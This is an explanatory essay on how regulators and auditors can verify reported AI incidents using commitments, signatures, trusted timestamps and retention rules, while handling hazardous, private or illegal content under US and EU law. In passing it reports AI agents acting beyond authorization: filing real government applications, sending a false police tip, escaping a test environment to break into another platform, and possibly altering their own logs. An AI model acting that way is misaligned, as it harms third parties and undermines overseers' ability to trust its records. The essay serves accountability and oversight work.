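# Verifying reported AI incidents without retaining the harmful content

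## What an outsider has to check, and why keeping the content is a problem

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or went beyond what its operator had authorized. Verifying one means checking, from outside the company that runs the system, whether the event happened as reported. The verifier may be a regulator or an independent auditor, for example. Verification is difficult because the evidence is normally a computer file, and the file may contain the content that made the event an incident, such as instructions that nobody should pass on or an image that is illegal to possess.

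Some incidents leave traces with third parties, while a chatbot's answer to one person leaves far less behind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The State Department could look for those applications in its own systems.

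In an invented case, a company, the provider, runs a text assistant. A user asks it a technical question and receives a hazardous answer. The provider reports the exchange to a regulator, and the user keeps a copy. Six months later, the regulator asks whether the exchange really happened.

The provider has, or once had, a transcript, the stored record of the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool use in that session. The user has a copy of what appeared on the screen, which anyone could have faked with a text editor. The regulator has only the provider's report. Neither the provider nor the user is a neutral witness, since the provider may face a penalty and the user may have a grievance.

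### How a report reaches the verifier

Developers report to regulators, and some jurisdictions legally require them to. However, according to CNA's September 2026 explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, US law contains no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Users mostly report to the company they dealt with. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem took it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10%. Human reports are still needed alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated systems reported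 38.3% of the incidents.

Researchers and members of the public can also submit cases to open collections such as the AI Incident Database. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) observed that these collections mainly gather what the media have already published, which is probably a small fraction of all incidents. Their editors are careful about what they claim. For example, the database fields listed in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) include an "alleged" developer and an "alleged" deployer. People can submit reports anonymously, which protects those who fear reprisals, but Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make a follow-up investigation difficult or impossible.

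Wei and Heim drew on nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, to describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialized, whether reporting is mandatory, how anonymous reporters are, and what the receiver does afterwards. Verification falls under the last dimension, along with audits and regulatory action. They also say the AI field has not yet agreed on how to investigate incidents.

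The checking therefore happens after evidence has started to disappear. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says the loss starts at the moment of the incident, because logs have limited retention periods and begin to roll over at once. She also describes clients who looked for logs and found that they had never stored them. Wityak's firm sells incident response, so she has a reason to stress urgency, but the mechanism she describes is ordinary and easy to believe. In the invented case, six months is long enough for a transcript to be lost without anyone intending it.

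### Six questions inside "did it happen?"

The regulator's question is too coarse to answer as it stands. It breaks into six:

1. Did the record exist at the stated time?
2. Is the record unaltered?
3. Did this model produce it?
4. Is the record complete?
5. Is the content as harmful as described?
6. Is the account of the causes right?

An outsider first has to check the timing, because a transcript that the provider could have typed last week is poor evidence of what happened six months ago. Incident reports also tend to involve several dates. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. Hoefer treats these as separate clocks. Sidhu and colleagues drafted a reporting template with start, detection and end dates, each of which the reporter marks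 as known, estimated or unknown. A verifier also needs the earliest date at which anyone can show that the record existed.

The familiar worry is that someone has altered the transcript. The provider could edit it to make the incident look less serious, or the user could edit their copy to make it look worse. AI agents, which act through software tools as well as producing text, add another risk because an agent with write access to its own logs can change them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions attempts to spoof or alter transcript evidence in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

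A record can be old and untouched and still have come from another company's model, a modified version of the model in question, or a person. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes investigators who frequently cannot determine which system was involved or how it had been modified. Contracts make this worse because confidentiality clauses typically stop the companies along a supply chain from seeing one another's data, so each can plausibly blame another. The summary does not claim consensus among the participants or give a count of such failures.

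A record can be unaltered and still be incomplete. Suppose the provider hands over only the last two messages of a forty-message conversation. Both are authentic, but the missing thirty-eight might show the user working patiently to get round the safeguards, or the assistant volunteering the material. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, illustrates this gap. Its log records decisions without the raw screen text, and a built-in check detects any change or reordering in the entries that remain, but the check still accepts a log that is empty or has had its end cut off.

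A verifier can in principle settle all of this without reading any of the hazardous answer, but judging how harmful the answer is requires a qualified person to read it. The provider may have called it hazardous out of caution when it was scientifically wrong or available in any textbook, or may have understated the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that regulators could require more supporting documentation for more severe incidents. That is a sensible way to keep costs down, but if the only severity rating comes from the provider, the provider in effect chooses how much scrutiny the incident gets.

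Verifying the cause of an incident takes the most material. The user may have written a jailbreak, a prompt built to get past a model's safeguards, or a filter may have been down. The cause can affect how the incident is classified. Hoefer explains that in the voluntary guidance three US agencies published in October 2026, a "control incident" requires significant uninstructed action by the AI agent, and actions that an adversary directs do not count as its primary cause. To reconstruct causes, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for the prompts, any outside material given to the model, its reasoning traces and planned actions, and its final outputs. In Sidhu and colleagues' template, reporters describe observable behaviour first and leave causal explanations out of that field. This separation is worth keeping because a provider can produce a genuine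 transcript and still be mistaken about why the model answered as it did.

### Hashes, signatures, encryption and custody

Four techniques recur in attempts to answer these questions, and people often credit them with more than they deliver.

A hash function is a published calculation that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same digest, and changing a single comma yields a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to reconstruct an unknown file from its digest alone. A regulator who received only the digest at the time of the report can therefore hash the transcript that the provider produces six months later and check whether the two digests match. *A Black Box for Agentic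 Processes* proposes this kind of comparison for an auditor who suspects that someone has edited an internal transcript. The comparison works only for records that somebody captured and hashed before the tampering.

A digital signature links a record to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can then check that the private key was used to sign that exact record. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the record is true, because a provider can sign a false transcript and anyone who steals the private key can sign any record.

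Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. This hides the content but does not prove where it came from or when.

Chain of custody is the documented record of who held a piece of evidence, when they held it, and what they did with it. The practice is older than computers and involves no mathematics. If an engineer at the provider exports the transcript, a lawyer stores it on a laptop for a month, and nobody writes this down, the regulator can't tell what happened to the transcript during that month. The weakness of chain of custody is that it depends on people keeping honest notes.

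### Four reasons not to keep the content

Keeping everything and giving the verifier a full copy would prepare for all six questions. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring records detailed enough for independent verification, and they concede that collecting less data to protect privacy can leave logs too coarse for that purpose. But privacy is only one objection to keeping a transcript, and the objections do not all have the same remedy. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) draws such distinctions on a small scale, with a separate rule for each kind of sensitive material in an agent's records: the system replaces a customer's identity with an opaque identifier, leaves private prompts out of ordinary audit exports, and reduces raw untrusted text to a category, a digest and a reason for withholding it.

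Some material is illegal to possess, most clearly child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which most people and organizations may not lawfully hold for any purpose, including proving that a model generated it. A locked archive or a confidentiality agreement does not make possession lawful. Encryption does not obviously help either, because whoever holds both the file and the key still holds the material. The solution is for a body with legal authority to take the content and for everyone else to keep at most a digest and the surrounding facts, such as the time and the model version.

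Dangerous information, such as an answer that would help someone build a weapon, poses a different problem because every additional copy is another chance of a leak. Destroying every copy would remove that risk, but then no one could ever determine whether the content was harmful, because an expert can't assess a digest. Wei and Heim describe a similar tension in incident reporting generally, where sharing information about security vulnerabilities, and perhaps about misuse, carries risks, but sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning from them. It is usually better to keep a single protected copy that a qualified reader can open when there is cause, perhaps held by a custodian (a party other than the developer that holds the evidence under agreed rules).

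When the material is private, the people at risk are the users, who didn't expect an investigator to read what they typed into a chatbot. Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, describes a judge's November 2025 order that OpenAI turn over 20 million conversations to lawyers for the New York Times Company in a copyright case. A company can't safely delete everything promptly, because it may have to preserve chats once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, as National Law Review's *AI Chats Are Discoverable—And Trigger Preservation Obligations* warns. The usual remedy is to remove or replace whatever identifies people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller logs if the case merits them. However, Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly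 anonymized data. Redaction also changes the file, so the redacted copy no longer matches a digest of the original.

The remaining category is commercial secrets, which include details of the model and often its reasoning text, the working that a model generates before its answer. Disclosing them hurts the developer, mainly by helping competitors. The remedy is to let the verifier see the material without taking any of it away, or to restrict who may see it. Croxton and colleagues proposed a national reporting hub in which only government agencies could see sensitive system specifications. Commercial secrecy deserves more suspicion than the other reasons, because the company under examination decides what to call secret, and the reasoning text it would most like to withhold may be the best evidence of what caused the incident.

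The transcript in the invented case falls under three of these headings because the answer is dangerous, the user's messages are private, and the provider regards the reasoning text as a trade secret. The provider has to treat these parts separately, since a single rule for the whole file would either expose sensitive material or destroy something the regulator needs.

Fear of liability, which none of the four reasons covers, also gives providers a motive not to keep content. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms with this fear may deliberately keep less documentation. An outsider cannot tell whether a provider deleted a transcript to protect a user or to protect itself, which is a good argument for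 settling the rules on retention before anything goes wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, accordingly recommends that reporting rules specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

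## Deciding what must be reported, kept or destroyed

Separate laws govern what a provider must do with the record of an AI incident. Some set deadlines for notifying an authority, others forbid deleting particular records, and privacy and criminal law can require deletion or make possession an offence. Legislatures wrote these rules at different times for different purposes, so a provider can comply with one and breach another.

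### What a report has to contain

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the enacted text counts the 15 days from discovery, a developer that notices an incident three months late can still report it on time. An analysis for the California State Assembly instead described the limit as 15 days from the incident.

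The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 and which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives developers 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

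Two articles of the EU AI Act require providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and the EU is phasing in the duties on such systems. These providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A general text assistant usually falls outside this category, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this.

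| Regime | Deadline | What the report contains | Access to underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, whether internal use was involved | The provisions on filing and reviewing reports give no such power |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | The same four items | No express power, but the state may write rules on post-incident information |
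| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement | The state can obtain a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on the harm | An incomplete first report is acceptable; the provider must then investigate and complete it | Authorities can obtain documentation and logs on a reasoned request |
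| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response, and a root-cause analysis that describes the relevant inputs and outputs | The European Commission can request documents and information |

None of these regimes requires the developer to attach a transcript to its first report. The Code of Practice comes closest because its root-cause analysis includes a description of the model's inputs and outputs, but that description is the developer's own account.

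The state laws also leave out most incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

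The invented case meets none of these. The answer was hazardous, but as far as anyone knows it has injured nobody, and the assistant did not deceive its developer. The provider's report would therefore be voluntary in all three states. Even if somebody had used the answer to cause mass harm, the law might not apply, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Nobody can apply that exclusion without reading the answer, so if the provider destroys it, nobody can determine whether the law applied.

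### The criticism that a summary is enough

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), complain that the state laws require "little more than the date of the event and a brief summary." Their example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They doubt that any of the three state definitions covers it. They also say a date and a summary would omit how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach.

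A developer could answer all those questions in plain English, but a verifier would need the prompts, configuration and timestamped logs to check the answers. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have rulemaking authority and investigative powers. They also think some severe incidents may call for a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the emergency.

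The short summary tells the authority that an incident happened without sending it a hazardous answer, and it is little enough work that a state can require one for a wide range of events, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. But the state reporting provisions contain no duty to preserve the transcript, so the developer can file the summary and then let the transcript expire, which seems harder to defend.

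The five-year retention rule in all three state laws applies only to documents that a developer publishes. When a developer publishes a safety framework or a transparency report, it may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not require it to keep a transcript that it never publishes, however serious the incident.

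### Whether the authority can ask for more

In New York, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must name a contact for the state's inquiries about the Act. The New York State Senate also authorized the responsible office to consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use this authority to require developers to preserve transcripts or produce them in a secure setting. Until it does, it can ask questions, but the Act does not expressly let it demand the records behind a report.

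New York law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a proposed successor to the law that would apply those amounts per day and require a senior officer to certify filings. Penalties this large give developers a reason to report accurately, but proving a report false would often require the transcript, which nobody was required to keep.

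Under the engrossed text in Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and the state receives a redacted copy. This is more access than California or New York provides, but the audit tests compliance with the developer's safety framework and related disclosures, and the text does not require the auditor to check any particular incident report. An auditor could still reasonably sample incident files, because the framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents.

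State attorneys general can also subpoena records under their general powers, and the parties to a lawsuit can demand documents from each other through discovery. Both take time, and neither can recover a transcript that the provider deleted before the demand arrived.

EU authorities have firmer powers. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must give an authority access to the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request, to the extent that the provider controls them. Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the system itself, because a provider will usually want to patch the model as soon as it gives a hazardous answer.

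Verifying a report is harder for someone outside government, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. New York's exemption is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The public gets an annual summary instead. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and those of New York and Illinois are due in 2028 and 2029. The New York and Illinois summaries will contain anonymized and aggregated information, which a journalist could not use to check a single reported exchange.

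### Rules that require a provider to keep records

The EU AI Act has the clearest general retention rule. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider of a high-risk system and the organization using it must keep its automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. In the invented case, the regulator asks after six months, so even if the rule applied to the provider's assistant, the logs might expire that same week. A log can also satisfy the Act without containing the text of every answer, because for most systems the Act specifies what the logs must make traceable but not exactly what they must record. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to keep their incident documentation longer, for at least five years from the incident or the document's creation, whichever is later.

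For CSAM specifically, US law sets out who holds the evidence, for how long and under what protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse. After reporting, the provider must preserve the reported contents for one year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in May 2024. It must store the material securely and limit which employees can access it. Under a related section, it must permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks.

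Litigation creates broader duties, often with little warning. If a company permanently loses records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them for a lawsuit it expected, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or can decide the case against the company. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a government body can ask a communications provider to hold existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks a court order or other legal process. A regulator that doubts a report could benefit from checking early whether it can make such a request, since preservation does not require anyone to read or transfer the content.

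A court order can override a company's deletion schedule. In The New York Times Company's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. A user's deleted chat from June 2025 was therefore more likely to survive than one from November 2025, for reasons unrelated to whether either chat involved an incident.

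Where no law or order applies, the provider's own policy decides. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations its systems had flagged as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and the safety classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI kept API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal needs. Google kept Gemini conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years. These periods are all maximums, so a company that deletes a flagged conversation after a week has still kept to its policy, and a verifier can't count on the record being there. Anthropic could also keep the scores for years after deleting a conversation, and it might then be able to show that a classifier had flagged the conversation but not what was in it.

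Companies will also want records of their own conduct. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write down when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. These notes are safe to keep for years, and a regulator would need them to check whether the company reported within the 72 hours.

### Rules that limit what anyone may keep

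The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as necessary. Under Article 17, a person can ask the company to erase their data, and the company normally has one month to respond. The user in the invented case might therefore ask the provider to delete the conversation it has just reported.

The provider can refuse to erase personal data to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The legal obligation has to come from EU or national law, so an American preservation order doesn't automatically qualify, and a company subject to both systems would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims. Both exceptions cover only necessary data, which might include the disputed conversation but hardly the user's entire history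 with the assistant. Replacing the user's name with a code number helps protect them, but the record remains personal data as long as someone can reconnect the two.

Where the GDPR applies to the service, it can also help a user who wants evidence preserved. Under Article 15, the user can request a copy of their data, and a copy from the provider is harder to dismiss than a screenshot. Under Article 18, a user who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the provider to keep it after the provider no longer needs it. A user who makes both requests in the first week is in a much stronger position six months later.

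This kind of balancing does not apply to CSAM. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess it, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. A user who saves such an image for six months as proof of what a model did would struggle to use that defence. The right course is to report the image at once and write down the time, the service and the circumstances.

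UK law likewise covers realistic computer-generated images, which it calls pseudo-photographs. A person charged with possession can offer a legitimate reason as a defence but must prove it in court, which makes the defence a poor basis for routine testing. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate CSAM. US federal law then had no comparable scheme for model testers. It protected providers who reported and preserved CSAM they came across, but that is different from permission to produce it in a test. The British proposal also concerned testing, so permission to test a model might not extend to archiving images from a customer's session as evidence.

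### Sorting the record by content

The table gives a reasonable default for each part of the record, which a court order or a specific law can override.

| Content | Treatment | Reason | What can stay in ordinary storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Transfer to the clearinghouse or police; preserve only what the law requires, then destroy | Possession is a crime for most people | Report number, time, model version |
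| Hazardous technical answer | Keep one encrypted copy | An expert may have to judge how harmful it is | Digest, time, model version, severity rating |
| The user's messages in the same conversation | Keep encrypted; replace names in any working copy | They may show how the answer came about | Digest and an opaque user code |
| The user's other conversations | Destroy, after recording a digest if a dispute might reach them | Data minimization | Digest, if recorded |
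| Reasoning text and internal instructions | Keep encrypted with restricted access | They may reveal the cause but are commercially sensitive | Digest and a list of what the provider withheld |
| Times, model version, filter results, access records | Keep | They carry little risk and support most of the checks | All of it |

The provider should distinguish carefully between the disputed conversation and the user's other conversations. If it could also discard messages it considered irrelevant within the disputed conversation, it would be choosing which evidence survives. Keeping the whole conversation in encrypted form until the period for disputes has passed is safer. Facts about the conversation can stay readable so that staff can answer routine questions without opening it.

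Apart from CSAM, the table lists material for destruction only if nobody is likely to dispute its meaning, because an expert can't judge a hazardous answer from its digest.

### How long to keep the encrypted copy

When a provider decides how long to keep the parts of a transcript that it may lawfully retain, it has to balance the risk of a leak against the risk of losing evidence. A transcript is more likely to leak the longer it exists, but if the provider deletes it sooner, more disputes will begin after the evidence has gone.

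Suppose that the archive has a 2% chance of a breach each year and that the risk is constant. The chance of at least one breach within *t* days is then

1 − 0.98^(*t*/365).

This gives a risk of about 0.17% for 30 days of storage, 1.0% for six months, 2% for one year, 4% for two years and 9.6% for five years. Extending storage from 30 days to a year adds about 1.83 percentage points.

Whether that is worth it depends on how many disputes begin after day 30. In an invented example, 5% of flagged conversations lead to a dispute, 60% of those disputes begin after day 30, and 10% begin after a year. If the provider deletes transcripts at day 30, 3% of all flagged conversations end in a dispute without a transcript (5% × 60%). If it deletes them after a year, only 0.5% do. The longer period preserves the evidence in 2.5% of flagged conversations but adds 1.83 percentage points of breach risk.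 On these figures, a year is the better choice if losing the evidence in a dispute is at least 0.73 times as bad as leaking the transcript (1.83 ÷ 2.5).

The result is sensitive to the dispute rate. If only 1% of flagged conversations lead to disputes, the longer period prevents the loss of needed evidence in 0.5% of flagged conversations, and that loss would have to be almost four times as bad as a leak to justify the longer period. Early deletion may well be right for an ordinary private conversation that a filter flagged by mistake. A reported incident is different because somebody has already drawn attention to it. If half of reported incidents later lead to disputes, and those disputes arise on the same timescale, a year's storage prevents the loss of needed evidence in 25% of reported incidents. It is then worthwhile even if losing the evidence is only 0.07 times as bad as a leak. This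 supports a short default period that becomes much longer once anyone files a report.

There do not seem to be good public figures for how late disputes begin, so a provider would have to estimate the share that begin late from its own complaints and legal claims. The false tip to the Philadelphia police suggests that 30 days can be too short. Anthropic took well over 30 days to detect it, so a 30-day rule would have erased the transcript before Anthropic knew there was an incident to report.

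The provider can also lower the breach rate by having one organization hold the encrypted file and another hold the key, so that an attacker has to breach both. If each has an independent 2% yearly risk, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.04%. Real breaches are rarely fully independent, since both organizations may use the same vulnerable software, but even a partial reduction makes a long retention period much easier to justify.

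In the invented case, the provider's filter flags the exchange and the provider reports it. The provider encrypts the full conversation and the reasoning text, extends the storage period from 30 days to a year, and leaves the time, the model version and the filter result readable. By the time the regulator asks for the transcript six months later, storing it has carried about a 1% risk of a breach, or less if someone else holds the key. If the provider had kept to its 30-day schedule, it would have deleted the transcript five months before the regulator asked.

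## Recording a digest before the content is deleted

The provider must compute a digest of the transcript while it still has the file. It can then delete the hazardous answer or hand it to someone else, and a verifier can still check any surviving copy against the digest. Hashing the whole transcript once with SHA-256, the obvious method, has two weaknesses. A digest of a short text can reveal the text, and the provider must disclose the whole transcript to prove what any part of it said.

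### Guessing the text behind a digest

An attacker who can't reverse a digest can still hash guesses until one matches. Suppose a user typed "Can my employer fire me for having", followed by the name of an illness, and the provider published a digest of that prompt. An attacker who lists 10,000 illnesses and 100,000 ways of wording the question has a billion guesses to hash.

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* describes a benchmark in which an RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for gaming, computed 27,681.6 million SHA-256 digests per second. At that speed, hashing all the candidates takes

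1,000,000,000 ÷ 27,681,600,000 ≈ 0.036 seconds.

A much slower card, the RX 460, computed 573 million hashes per second in a benchmark using the password-guessing program hashcat, so it would need about 1.7 seconds. These speeds are for short inputs. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so a 200-character prompt takes about four times as long. Loading such a large list from disk may take longer than hashing it, but the user's question is still exposed almost immediately.

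Other parts of the record are even easier to guess. Six months contain about 15.8 million seconds, so the faster card could try every possible time of the exchange in under a thousandth of a second. A classifier result that can only be "flagged" or "not flagged" takes at most two guesses. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes splitting each event into fields, hashing every field and signing the set. This suits an incident record, but Kao's construction adds no secret value to the fields before hashing, so anyone who obtained the digests could recover the fields with few possible values.

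### Commitments and salts

The remedy is to mix in a salt, a long random value that the provider keeps secret. The result is a commitment:

*C* = *H*(salt || message)

Here *H* is SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining the salt and the message end to end before hashing. The provider can publish *C* immediately. To open the commitment later, it reveals the salt and the message, and anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with *C*.

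*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning nobody can open it to a different message.

The salt makes the commitment hiding. An attacker who guesses the right prompt still can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, and a 256-bit salt has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. Trying them all against a single candidate prompt would take the RTX 5090 more than 10^59 years. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, recommends a 128-bit salt, which would already take about 4 × 10^20 years, but the longer salt adds only 16 bytes.

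The hash function makes the commitment binding. To pass off a different message as the original, the provider would need two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The salt's length must be fixed in advance, because otherwise the provider could claim that the first few characters of the message belonged to the salt.

### The procedure

In the invented case, the provider's filter flags the exchange. The provider then takes these steps:

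1. **Freeze the transcript.** It stops automatic deletion and editing, exports one copy, and notes who exported it and when.
2. **Put it in a fixed byte format.** It follows published rules for character codes, spaces, line breaks and the order of the fields.
3. **Split it into fields.** These are the prompt, the output, the time, the model version and the classifier result. In a longer conversation, each message gets its own field.
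4. **Commit to each field.** It generates a new random salt for every field and computes a separate commitment.
5. **Sign the list of commitments.** The signature ties the list to the provider's key.
6. **Obtain a trusted timestamp.** It sends a digest of the signed list to an independent service, which returns a signed statement of the time.
7. **Check the result, then delete or transfer the content.** It recomputes every commitment from the saved copy first, since it can't correct a mistake after deletion.

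The byte format matters because computers can store identical text in different ways. Fett and colleagues show three valid encodings of the surname Möbius. One contains the letter ö, another replaces it with an escape code, and the third adds line breaks. All three represent the same name, but each has a different digest.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends fixed formatting rules, such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for structured data. Fett and colleagues instead hash one exact encoded string and later give the verifier that same string. This leaves less room for arguments about formatting, but it works only for people who have the string. The user in the invented case would have to rebuild it from their own copy, so the provider needs published rules.

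Fett and colleagues also hash each field's name together with its value. Without the name, a provider that had committed to "2.1" could later present it as either a model version or a classifier score. They require a different salt for every field. If all five fields shared a salt, opening the model version would reveal the salt, and an attacker could go back to guessing the prompt.

### Trusted timestamps

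A signature shows who fixed the list, but the provider can put any date on a file it signs itself. Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They first considered a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that stores a copy of each document and records when it arrived. They objected that the service could read every document, lose or corrupt its copy, or collude with a client to falsify the date.

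Their solution was to send the service only a hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it to the client, so it never receives the document and doesn't have to store anything. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, made this approach an internet standard. Under the standard, the service may check the hash's length but must not examine it in any other way, and it must leave the requester's identity out of the signed token. The provider in the invented case can therefore obtain a timestamp without telling the service that an incident has occurred.

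The timestamp gives only the latest date at which the list could have been created. If a provider waited three weeks after creating the list to request a timestamp, the token would look the same as if the provider had created the list that morning. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document is no older than a certain date, you have to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then. A provider could include that day's closing share prices in the list, but this is rarely worth the trouble, since the usual suspicion is that someone created a record late and backdated it.

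A timestamp can also help the regulator check whether the provider met a reporting deadline. If the provider requests individual timestamps only for exchanges it considers incidents, a timestamp from Monday contradicts a claim that it first noticed the exchange on Thursday.

The timestamping service could be dishonest, or someone could steal its signing key. Adams and colleagues say that after a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key. They suggest that the service keep an audit trail of all its tokens, which might separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. As an alternative, they suggest that the client obtain tokens from two services.

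In one of Haber and Stornetta's schemes for constraining a dishonest service, each certificate includes details of the previous one, so the service can't insert a backdated certificate without contradicting certificates that other clients already hold. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used this idea since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times. If Surety rewrote the sequence, the new hashes would not match those in newspapers that readers already own.

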